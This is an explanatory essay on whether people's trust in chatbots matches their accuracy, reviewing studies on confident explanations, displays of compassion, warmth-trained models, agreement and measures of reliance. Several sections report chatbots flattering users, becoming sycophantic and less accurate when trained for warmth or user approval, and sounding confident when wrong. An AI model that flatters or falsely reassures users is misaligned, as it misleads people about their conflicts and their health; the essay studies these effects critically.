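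Unlike the patient, these children could check what they were told about the familiar objects, because they already knew the right names. The evolutionary argument also concerns communication between people, who often meet again and can punish a liar. It gives little reason to expect that our vigilance will work on a machine that can easily write a persuasive paragraph for or against anything.

### Long and confident explanations

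Readers of a chatbot's answer usually have only its words to go on. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much those words help people judge whether an answer is right. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study, according to UC Irvine (2025). The 301 participants each read 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the main comparison, every answer came with the model's ordinary explanation. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer.

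The models, which are now old, assigned probabilities that distinguished fairly well between their right and wrong answers. These probabilities scored between 75% and 78% on the measure of discrimination described earlier, where chance is 50%, while the participants' estimates scored only 59% to 60%. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

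Participants also overestimated how accurate the models were on multiple-choice questions. This finding is less certain, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the two models got only 55% and 50% of them right. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would look overconfident on this set. The discrimination result doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns only how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones within the set.

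In a second set of experiments, the researchers began explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of how confident the model was. Participants were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although those who read long explanations were no better at spotting errors than those who read a bare answer of about nine words.

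Length is a reasonable cue among people, since someone who can explain a drug interaction in detail has probably studied it. But a language model can write a hundred words in support of a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Participants' own knowledge didn't make up for this. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

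### Displays of compassion and guilt

Emotional displays may mislead people more than long explanations do. Masotti argues in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* that these displays are evidence of trustworthiness in humans but not in most current AI systems.

In people, compassion includes some motivation to relieve another person's suffering. If your car broke down on a deserted road and two strangers offered to help, you would probably trust the one with a warm smile and a worried voice more than the one with a blank face and a monotone. Guilt matters in a similar way after someone has wronged you. If a friend who gossiped about you apologises without any sign of feeling bad, you will doubt her promise to stop.

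Masotti thinks people apply these generalisations to AI systems, most of which are untrustworthy, and so misplace their trust. He calls this the "Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap". In his example, Alan tells a chatbot called FriendGPT about his mental health. It replies that it hurts to hear how tough things have been and that it will be there when he needs it. Alan begins to count on it, although the company that owns FriendGPT could shut it down at any time.

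Good evidence supports the claim that people treat machines like this. In experiments that Masotti cites, people were excessively polite when giving computers feedback on their performance, even though they denied that computers have feelings. He also quotes Sherry Turkle's account of a study in which a robot's developer spent half an hour showing children that it was only a machine following instructions. Within minutes, they were competing for its attention again. But being polite to a machine doesn't show that people trust it, and adults may be less susceptible than children.

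Masotti's claim about human emotions is true in some settings and false in others. He concedes that some people fake compassion, but says they are not the norm. Suppose that of 100 acquaintances, 60 care about you, 38 are indifferent and two are manipulators. If 80% of those who care, 20% of the indifferent and both manipulators respond to your troubles with sympathy, then about 83% of the sympathetic ones care. Now suppose that of 100 strangers who start romantic conversations online, 30 care, 20 are indifferent and 50 are running scams. With the same rates of sympathy, only 31% of the sympathetic strangers care. That is barely higher than the 30% who care among all the strangers, so their sympathy is almost worthless as evidence.

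The medium of a cue also affects how reliable it is. The two strangers on the road differ in their faces and voices, which are harder to control than words. Masotti says Alan's trust would probably have been appropriate if a human had given him FriendGPT's reply. That seems too generous for a typed reply, since anyone can type that they are sorry.

Masotti also claims that most current AI systems are untrustworthy on every major view of trustworthy AI. He considers views that require the right motives, a response to being relied on, or shared values, but leaves out less demanding accounts, such as Gambetta's and Simion and Kelp's, under which a chatbot could be trustworthy. His main point doesn't depend on this claim, though. If developers give every companion chatbot a compassionate manner, whether or not it is reliable, that manner can't help Alan identify the reliable ones. Masotti says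 that even if FriendGPT were reliable, its show of compassion would not be evidence of that.

A chatbot's apology may be slightly better evidence of how it will behave than its expressions of compassion. A model's replies depend on the earlier text of the conversation, so after apologising for an insult it may be less likely to repeat it in that conversation. This effect would disappear in a new conversation that doesn't include the apology.

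### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found evidence that making a chatbot warmer can make it less accurate, so a warm manner could be a bad sign. It could instead be a useful cue if developers who worked carefully on a chatbot's tone also worked carefully on its accuracy.

Researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to sound warmer without changing its content. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

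The warm versions made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. On medical questions, their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. The average rise was 7.4 points on questions without added personal remarks, although the paper's abstract mentions rises of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original versions grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. A patient who writes that she feels low and is fairly sure her tablets are safe together would give the chatbot both cues if she were wrong about the tablets.

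A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) uses the example of the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models label the claim a hoax, but a warmer one might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These versions did about as well as the originals or better, so further training alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. Apart from the smallest one, the warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so lost knowledge alone doesn't explain the errors either. The warm models seem to have become less likely to state an unwelcome fact.

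This is good evidence that making a model warmer can make it less accurate, but weaker evidence about which product to choose, because a warm version of a strong model may still be more accurate than a blunt version of a weak one. Commercial developers may also use more sophisticated training that avoids some of the loss in accuracy.

### Agreement

People have some reason to trust a source that agrees with them. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that she was right in a quarrel with her sister. By her estimate, an adviser who judges quarrels correctly 90% of the time has a 74% chance of agreeing with her (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), while one who guesses has a 50% chance. An adviser's agreement is therefore some evidence that he is a good judge.

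A flatterer would agree every time. If someone thinks her adviser is equally likely to be a flatterer or a good judge, and a good judge would agree with her about 75% of the time, then his agreement should lower her confidence that he is a good judge from 50% to about 43%. The right response to agreement therefore depends on how common flatterers are, and many current chatbots affirm people's actions much more often than human advisers do.

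In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to sycophantic chatbots in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. In the other two, participants were given an imaginary conflict and read a single reply that either took their side or criticised them.

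The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues reports that after the live chats, participants' trust in the flattering version's performance was 8% higher than in the critical version's, and their trust in its morals was 9% higher. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the flattering version again. After chatting with it, they were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

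Participants apparently didn't notice the flattery, since they called the AI objective or unbiased about as often when it flattered them as when it criticised them. In an experiment added in the published version, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Neither the stated source nor the reply's tone, friendly or machine-like, made a significant difference to how much the flattery affected their view of the conflict. The verdict therefore seems to have mattered more here than the emotional manner that concerns Masotti.

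An important limitation is that the researchers compared flattery with condemnation, telling the critical version to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked the condemnation more than they liked the flattery, and a fair-minded chatbot might have earned as much trust as the flattering one. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, so some of the people the chatbot supported were presumably in the right.

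### Distrust after one mistake

Cues can also make people distrust a good source. Everett and colleagues report that trust in an AI system falls quickly when people see it make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

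Whether a mistake should reduce trust depends on what it indicates about performance on other tasks. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan on how we generalise from one ability to another. If a friend is fussy about grammar, we may assume she is also good at constructing sentences. The researchers argue that people form beliefs about language models in the same way.

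These generalisations can go badly wrong with machines. Suppose 1% of competent pharmacists and 10% of incompetent ones would miscount the letters in a short word. A miscount should then multiply the odds that a pharmacist is incompetent by ten. Language models can fail at such counting while doing well at other tasks. If 40% of the models that are reliable about drug interactions would miscount, and 50% of the unreliable ones, a miscount should multiply the odds that a model is unreliable about them by only 1.25. A patient who gave up on a chatbot because it couldn't count letters would be treating its mistake like a person's. She would make the same error in reverse if she trusted it about medicines because it wrote a good poem.

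An error about medicines is much better evidence, but the patient may not notice it, because a wrong reassurance looks just like a correct one. Absurd mistakes are easy to see, so a system that rarely makes them may still lose more trust than one that often makes plausible errors.

### Distrust based on prejudice

A speaker's identity is sometimes a misleading cue. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than he deserves. Her best-known example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. Fricker holds that such a hearer wrongs the speaker in his capacity as someone who knows things.

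The hearer can suffer too. In the earlier example, the pharmacist's warning had a likelihood ratio of 4.5, so it should have raised the patient's estimate of danger from 10% to 33%. If she treats the ratio as 1.5 because of his foreign accent, her estimate rises to only about 14%, and she may take the tablets.

A patient who distrusts a pharmacist because of an accent would need evidence that pharmacists with that accent are worse at their job, even though they passed the same licensing exam, before she could claim to be judging by probability. Prejudice, as Fricker understands it, also resists counterevidence. A patient who was really judging by probability would change her mind after the pharmacist gave a few good answers.

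But she may never hear those answers, because people avoid sources they distrust. The pharmacist may also become stiff or hesitant if he expects customers to doubt him, and his hesitation can look like ignorance. Jason D'Cruz stresses that distrust has moral and epistemic risks of its own, since it can dishonour and alienate people who do not deserve it. He therefore recommends humble trust.

Stereotypes can also give a source too much credibility. Many people expect computers to be neutral, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had a stronger effect on participants who considered their adviser more objective.

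### When developers train on approval

Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, so the cues that users reward can become more common. Suppose a chatbot gets half of a set of hard questions right. At first, it uses a warm, confident tone in 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so an answer with that tone has a 67% chance of being right. Users like the tone and rate those answers higher. After training on the ratings, the chatbot uses the tone in 98% of its answers, whether right or wrong, so an answer with that tone now has only a 50% chance of being right. The chatbot is still as accurate, but its tone no longer helps users tell which answers are right.

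Accuracy may fall as well. Suppose users choose between a blunt correct answer and a pleasant wrong one. If they notice the error 30% of the time and otherwise choose the pleasant answer, 70% of their choices will train the model to give the wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that something like this may partly explain why warmth and errors go together, since raters may reward warmth over correctness.

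Cheng and colleagues think that training on users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering. They add that developers have little incentive to reduce the flattery, because it encourages people to use their products. Their experiments support the premise that users prefer flattery, but did not measure what happens during training.

Confidence tricksters exploit the same preferences, but each can deceive only a limited number of people, while a company can change a chatbot's manner in millions of conversations at once. The old cues remain fairly reliable among friends and colleagues, so people have little reason to stop responding to them.

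Developers sometimes resist the trend. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI reversed a change to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. Some newer models do better on sycophancy tests. But these tests are easiest to build for questions with known answers, and Cheng and colleagues point out that questions about personal conflicts have no agreed answer to check against.

Even expressions of doubt could lose their value. "I am not sure" can be a useful warning if a model uses it mainly when it is likely to be wrong. But if users came to prefer chatbots that sound modest, a developer who trained on their approval could end up with a model that sounded equally unsure about everything.

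## How to measure whether trust is calibrated

A chatbot's manner can raise people's trust without changing its accuracy. To find out whether trust still matches accuracy, researchers have to measure both and decide what counts as a match. In an experiment, they can measure accuracy by choosing questions with known answers. Trust is harder to measure because nobody can observe an attitude directly.

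### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration, one of three ways Lee and See assess trust in a system, is how closely a person's trust corresponds to what the system can do. It describes the person's attitude, unlike confidence calibration, which describes the system's own statements. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is what Lee and See call distrust.

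Resolution is how well trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three chatbots answer 60%, 80% and 95% of medical questions correctly, and a patient expects 75%, 78% and 82%. She is right on average, since both sets have a mean of about 78%. But her resolution is poor, because her trust varies by only seven points while their accuracy varies by 35. Another patient expects 45%, 65% and 80%. She underestimates every chatbot by 15 points, but her resolution is good, so she knows which one to ask.

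Specificity has two forms. Trust has high functional specificity if it distinguishes between a system's parts or tasks, such as answering medical questions and answering tax questions. It has high temporal specificity if it follows changes in the system's trustworthiness over time or between situations.

A single rating, such as 8 out of 10, can show at most whether trust is too high or too low overall. To measure resolution and specificity, researchers need the same person to rate several systems, tasks or occasions.

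### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished "misuse", which is inappropriate reliance on automation, from "disuse", which is the rejection of automation that could have helped. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted their autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. Their example of disuse comes from some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

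Overtrust can lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse, but both can have other causes. An operator may leave a controller off because switching it on takes effort, for example, so disuse does not by itself show distrust. Disuse is probably also harder to notice than misuse, because a crash leads to an investigation, whereas a mill that runs a little less efficiently than it could may attract no attention.

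### Questionnaires

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it, either with one direct question, such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?", or with a scale of many items. Everett and colleagues point out that these scales often include questions about what the system is like as well as questions about whether the person trusts it. Someone could answer yes to "Is ChatGPT reliable?" and still be unwilling to depend on it.

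Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers can fully separate trust from belief about reliability, or that they should always try. Measuring the two together does limited harm for informants, because trusting what a source says consists partly of believing it accurate. It does more harm when belief and trust diverge. A frightened climber who knows that her rope is safe would give it the highest rating for reliability, and the questionnaire would wrongly record that she trusts it.

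Questionnaires also use scales that are hard to compare with performance. If a patient "strongly agrees" that a chatbot is reliable, researchers can't tell whether she expects it to be right 80% or 99% of the time. Asking her to estimate its accuracy as a percentage solves this problem, but still measures only her belief.

General attitudes also don't reliably predict misuse. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of a system's failures, while the others detected only 18.7%, the reverse of what the scale's name suggests. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but they leave this as a question for further research.

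### How often people follow advice

Researchers can watch what people do instead of giving them questionnaires. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. User A accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. User B accepts 66 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. User C accepts 80% of the answers at random. Since each question has two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one.

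| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Final answers correct | Overreliance | Underreliance | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 14 | 82 | 70% | 5% | 74 |
| B | 66 | 4 | 82 | 20% | 17.5% | 34 |
| C | 64 | 16 | 68 | 80% | 20% | 96 |

Overreliance in the table is the share of wrong answers the user accepts, and underreliance is the share of right answers she rejects. The last column assumes that accepting an error is five times as bad as rejecting a right answer. The weighted total of mistakes is then 14 × 5 + 4 = 74 for A and 4 × 5 + 14 = 34 for B.

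A and B both end with 82 correct answers, so a researcher who looked only at final accuracy would think they used the system equally well. But B does much better if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it would if each accepted error put a patient in hospital. A does better if the reverse is true.

C follows the system exactly as often as it is right, but this doesn't help her, because she is just as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. She gets only 68 answers right, and would have got 80 by accepting everything.

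*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used such behavioural measures. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Thirteen measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. Overreliance alone is a poor measure of calibration, because a user who rejected every answer would show no overreliance but would get only 20 of the 100 questions right.

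### Why trust and reliance are different quantities

How much a person trusts a system is different from how often she should rely on it. Suppose a patient is 80% confident in every answer a system gives and has no other information. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, she should accept every answer, because each is more likely to be right than wrong. But if accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad, she should accept only answers in which she is more than 5/6, or about 83%, confident. She should then accept none of them, even though her trust is still 80%.

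Information about individual answers can change the best rate again. Someone who could spot every error would accept the 80 correct answers and reject the 20 wrong ones. She would follow the system as often as C does but get all 100 questions right.

Confusing these quantities can lead to contradictory conclusions, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Suppose a user accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. She gets 76 questions right, four fewer than the system does alone, so it seems she should have followed it more. But 16 of her 24 mistakes came from following it, which suggests she should have followed it less. The underlying problem is that she can barely tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

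Rates of reliance can also mislead when researchers use them to calculate a trust score. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness during a conversation and intervenes if the two scores differ too much. In the trust score, whether the user accepts the chatbot's output counts more than five times as much as her own ratings. A user who accepted an answer only because she was in a hurry would therefore seem to trust the system.

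The trustworthiness score doesn't directly measure how good the answers are, because it starts from a general benchmark and then depends on an observer's judgement of events in the conversation. After 144 recorded steps in 15 sessions, Ding and colleagues concluded that such a system should compare the underlying evidence instead of two summary scores.

### Changes of mind after advice

A person can agree with an AI system without relying on it. If a patient already thinks two tablets are safe together and a chatbot gives the same answer, her final answer doesn't show whether the chatbot influenced her. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answers.

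Suppose A and B had first answered the 100 questions on their own, and each had got 67 right. Each was wrong on 30 questions that the system got right, and right on 17 that it got wrong. After seeing the advice, A corrected 26 of those 30 errors but kept only 6 of the 17 right answers that the system contradicted. B corrected 16 errors and kept 16 of the 17 right answers. Both gained 15 correct answers overall and finished with 82.

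Researchers call the share of errors that a person corrects "relative AI reliance", which is 87% for A and 53% for B. They call the share of right answers that the person keeps when the system is wrong "relative self-reliance", which is 35% for A and 94% for B. A gains more from the system's good advice, but B is misled much less often by its bad advice.

Guo and colleagues also look only at cases where the person and the system disagree, but they separate two sources of loss. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. They measure both against a rational person who makes the best use of the available information.

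A and B each disagreed with the system on 47 questions. Suppose they had enough information to work out that it was right on 30 of these, and that all mistakes were equally serious. A followed the system on 37 questions, so she would have made at least 7 mistakes even if she had chosen the best 37. She made 15, so 7 came from following it too often and 8 from choosing the wrong cases. B followed it on only 17 questions, which meant rejecting at least 13 of its correct answers. B also made 15 mistakes, so 13 came from following it too rarely and 2 from choosing the wrong cases. B mainly needs to follow the system more often, whereas A needs to follow it less often and also needs help recognising its errors.

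This separation changed what some earlier experiments seemed to show. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system. They followed it too often, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had encouraged overreliance. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that following the system at the right rate would have gained people very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the system was so much better than the participants that almost nobody could have improved on always following its advice, so the experiment reveals little about whether people know when to follow advice.

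For numerical answers, researchers can measure the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice. If a patient first puts the chance of a side effect at 20%, a chatbot gives 60% and she settles on 30%, she has moved a quarter of the way.

Even a change of mind does not prove trust. Everett and colleagues note that researchers often describe such changes as persuasion. A patient who thinks poorly of a chatbot may still see that its argument is good, just as she might accept a sound proof from a known liar. She is then relying on the argument rather than the chatbot's word. Asking for her own answer first also makes the experiment less like ordinary use, because people often consult a chatbot when they don't have an answer.

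### Changing the system to see whether trust follows

Trust can match a system's accuracy by luck, as Ruth's did when her friendly chatbot happened to be accurate. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) proposes a causal test that can detect this. The paper calls trust "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, which tracking also requires.

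In one test, researchers measure a person's trust, change how trustworthy the system really is, and measure her trust again. They might weaken the system, improve its predictions or replace it with one that is always right. The more this changes her trust, the more of that trust was warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of an attractive interface, which often comes with an accurate model because a company with a large budget can afford both. Trust based on the interface would fail the test, as Ruth's would. When researchers change the model, they must keep the interface the same, or they won't know which change the user responded to.

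Researchers also have to specify what people are trusting the system to do. A system might become less accurate but still protect its users' privacy as well as before, and someone who trusted it only to protect her privacy would have no reason to trust it less.

The test shows whether trust changes, but not whether it is at the right level. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and a user's estimate of it falls from 95% to 85%. She has responded to the change, but she overestimated the system's accuracy by 15 points before it and by 25 points afterwards. If her estimate had stayed the same, she might have been indifferent to the errors or seen too few of them. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by also asking which answers she thought were wrong.

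### Estimates that changed while accuracy did not

The causal test needs a comparison group whose system stays the same, because people's estimates can change even when the system doesn't. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) found this in three experiments on how giving feedback to a system affects people's opinion of it. The system was right 80% of the time in every round, although some participants believed it was learning from them.

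In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which an AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had prepared the boxes themselves. Some participants only marked each image as right or wrong, while others also deleted mistaken boxes and drew new ones. After each round, all participants estimated the system's accuracy.

The estimates were lower after the third round than after the first. Participants who had corrected the boxes also viewed the system's changes more negatively. The paper's abstract reports that giving feedback on such a task lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. But in this experiment the type of feedback had no significant effect on either, though its effect on perceived accuracy was borderline. An earlier study by the same team had found both effects, and the new experiment reused some of that study's data. The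 evidence that correcting errors lowers trust is therefore weaker than the abstract suggests.

The other two experiments used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and displayed the five words that most influenced each decision. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages. Some gave no feedback, some corrected the system's decisions, and others also chose better words. This time, the estimates rose after each round among 144 online workers. Among 94 computer science students, who saw the rounds in varying orders, the estimates were higher after the third round than after the first. The amount of feedback did not significantly affect perceived accuracy or trust.

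Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how subjective the feedback is. People who redraw a box around a face are correcting an obvious mistake, which they may remember, while people who choose the most relevant words are comparing the system's reasoning with their own and may come to accept it. This may be part of the explanation, but the estimates also rose among people who gave no feedback. The tasks also differ in other ways. For instance, people can spot a missed face at a glance, but they have to read a passage before they can judge its subject.

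The researchers had excluded anyone who judged too many individual outputs incorrectly, so the remaining participants could recognise most errors when they saw them. Yet they thought an unchanging system was getting worse in one task and better in the other. Evidently, people who judge single answers well can still misjudge a system's overall accuracy.

Such drift could spoil a causal test. If researchers weakened the face detector between rounds and trust fell, part of the fall might have happened anyway. If they weakened the text system, the upward drift could hide a fall in trust caused by the change.

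The experiments also show the problem with questionnaires. To measure trust, Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system was reliable, whether its output was as good as a highly competent person's, and whether it was easy to follow. Participants could agree with all three statements and still be unwilling to depend on the system for anything.

### Laboratory tasks with little at stake

Nothing bad happened to participants who overlooked a badly drawn box. Jacovi and colleagues hold that an experiment can measure trust only if the person faces a risk, meaning that she regards a bad outcome as both possible and undesirable. They examined seven collections of language tasks that researchers commonly use to study AI explanations. In only two or three did the tasks take enough effort that people would need help and plausibly cause harm if the help was wrong.

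The participants are often unlike the people who would use such systems at work. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and that about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. An online worker's readiness to accept a label on a photograph is weak evidence of how a doctor would respond to an AI system's diagnosis. Seven experiments also simulated the AI system. Simulation lets researchers control the system's accuracy, which Honeycutt and colleagues held at exactly 80%.

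Laboratory tasks also have known answers, because researchers need them to judge whether a participant was right to follow the advice. Many of the decisions people bring to chatbots have no known answer. A pharmacologist can check a chatbot's reply about whether two tablets are safe together, but there is no known answer to whether a patient should give up a stressful job for the sake of her blood pressure.

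### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrated trust is too narrow an aim for "large-world" problems, in which people may not know all the options, what could happen or even what they want. They accept that calibration is useful for "small-world" problems, in which people know the options and the possible outcomes. The alignment in their title involves people and AI systems working out the goals and uncertainties of a decision together.

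They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The recommendation was correct and she followed it, yet it isn't obvious that she decided well. She could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called a more experienced hiker.

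Benk and Sokol identify three assumptions behind measures of calibration: someone knows which answers are correct, the standard for judging them stays the same, and the person's goals and options are fixed in advance. All three can fail in a large-world problem. Trusting advice is also only one way to cope with uncertainty. Others include following a rule and proceeding in small steps. They therefore want researchers to pay more attention to how people choose a strategy and work out their goals, and to how AI systems could help with both.

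The hiker's accident is not a good objection to calibration as Lee and See understand it. Their functional specificity requires her to trust the tool only about what it does well, which here is measuring distance, and so gives her no reason to trust it about safety in a storm. But Benk and Sokol are right that a researcher who recorded only whether she took the recommended path would not learn whether she had thought of turning back.

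The lack of a known answer is less of an obstacle than they suggest when similar cases recur. Nobody can know in advance whether this hiker will fall, but if the tool put the chance of injury on the left path at 5% in such weather, we could use the records of many hikers to check whether that figure was about right. The objection is stronger for decisions that rarely recur, such as whether a particular patient should leave her job.

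Their point about a changing standard is the most persuasive. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a flattering chatbot made people more convinced that they had been right in a quarrel. If researchers had judged the chatbot's advice by what its users thought afterwards, flattery would have seemed like good advice. Researchers can still check whether a chatbot reports its sources accurately, admits what it doesn't know and gives the same advice to people who hope for different answers. A person's trust can match these qualities even when nobody can say whether the advice was correct.

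Benk and Sokol also think the framework of Guo and colleagues works only once somebody has settled what the decision is about. This is fair, since calculating losses requires a payoff for each outcome. However, Benk and Sokol offer no alternative measure. They admit that judging the process is difficult, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after her head injury.

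Their proposal would also require calibrated trust. If the hiker asks an AI system to list her options, she depends on it to include the safest one. She can question a bad recommendation when she knows the alternatives, but if the list leaves out turning back, she may never think of it. Researchers would find it harder to check whether her trust in the list was well placed, because they would have no complete list to compare it with.

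## How calibrated trust can be cultivated

Suppose researchers find that a patient accepts too many of her chatbot's wrong answers about medicines. They could change the chatbot, the way it presents its answers, her own habits, or the institutions that oversee the company behind it. Simply making her more suspicious would be a poor remedy, because she would also reject answers that could help her. O'Neill argues that the aim is well-placed trust, which for this patient means trusting right answers more than wrong ones.

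### Stating how sure it is

The chatbot could tell the patient when it is unsure. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". They also relied on "I would answer it's" 68% of the time, so they seem to assume fair confidence when an answer doesn't mention any. The figures are all multiples of 4% and may come from as few as 25 judgements each, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance.

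*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people make better decisions when an AI expresses doubt. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and could look things up. One group worked without AI. The others also read answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on only half the questions. In two of these groups, half the answers expressed doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems").

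Participants who read AI answers that expressed doubt in the first person agreed with the AI less often, and got more questions right, than those who read answers that expressed no doubt. An exploratory analysis suggested that they followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Doubt expressed impersonally had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

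The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong. Participants probably did better because they relied less on a system that was wrong half the time. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the same random doubts might have led them to reject more right answers than wrong ones.

The patient benefits much more if her chatbot says it is unsure mainly when it is wrong. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gets ten wrong and says it is unsure about 20. If eight of the errors are among those 20, she can catch all eight by taking those questions to a pharmacist who knows the answers. If the chatbot flags answers at random, checking the 20 it flags will catch only two errors on average.

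Researchers have more recently tested more detailed ways of showing uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Half the answers were right. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and another saw a single bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a percentage for each step, and a fourth saw the uncertain words shaded red.

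The shaded words were meant as a warning, but people who saw them agreed with the model more often. Perhaps marking a few words in red made the rest of the answer look safe. The bar and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they made participants less confident in their own answers. Those who saw the diagram also used internet searches and links less to check answers, apparently because they relied on the percentages instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, possibly because the questions were so hard.

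The experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of detail from the effect of the estimates' quality, because the displays used estimates produced by different methods. The shading came from the probability of each word, and a model can give "drug" a low probability just because "medicine" would fit as well. The bar and the diagram used percentages the model supplied, and models often give high confidence to wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to test the estimates models currently produce, so their results don't show how well people would use better ones.

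If the patient needs to be more than 83% confident before she takes the tablets, as in the earlier example, a percentage would be more useful to her than a phrase. "Fairly sure" doesn't tell her whether she can be that confident. But Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people, including experts, often misinterpret numerical probabilities, so the chatbot could give both the number and the phrase.

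### Declining to answer

Sometimes the chatbot should not answer. Suppose 80 of the patient's 100 questions are about common medicines, on which it is 95% accurate, and 20 are about rare ones, on which it is 60% accurate. If it answers everything, it gets 88 right. If it declines the 20 questions about rare medicines, 95% of its answers are right, and she doesn't have to interpret any expression of doubt.

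She also loses 12 right answers to avoid eight wrong ones. This is a good trade if she can ask a pharmacist the other 20 questions, but a bad one if she asks a friend who is right only half the time, since she would then get ten right instead of 12. A useful refusal should therefore include who can answer.

A chatbot could also say in advance that it is good on common interactions and weak on rare ones. Jones requires this kind of signal for rich trustworthiness. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) uses a system that recognises skin cancer and signals its limits case by case. It gives each image a melanoma score and a reliability score, which is low if the image is unlike those the model learned from. In one example, the melanoma score is 98 out of 100 but the reliability score is only 11. Someone who saw only the first number might think the diagnosis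 was nearly certain.

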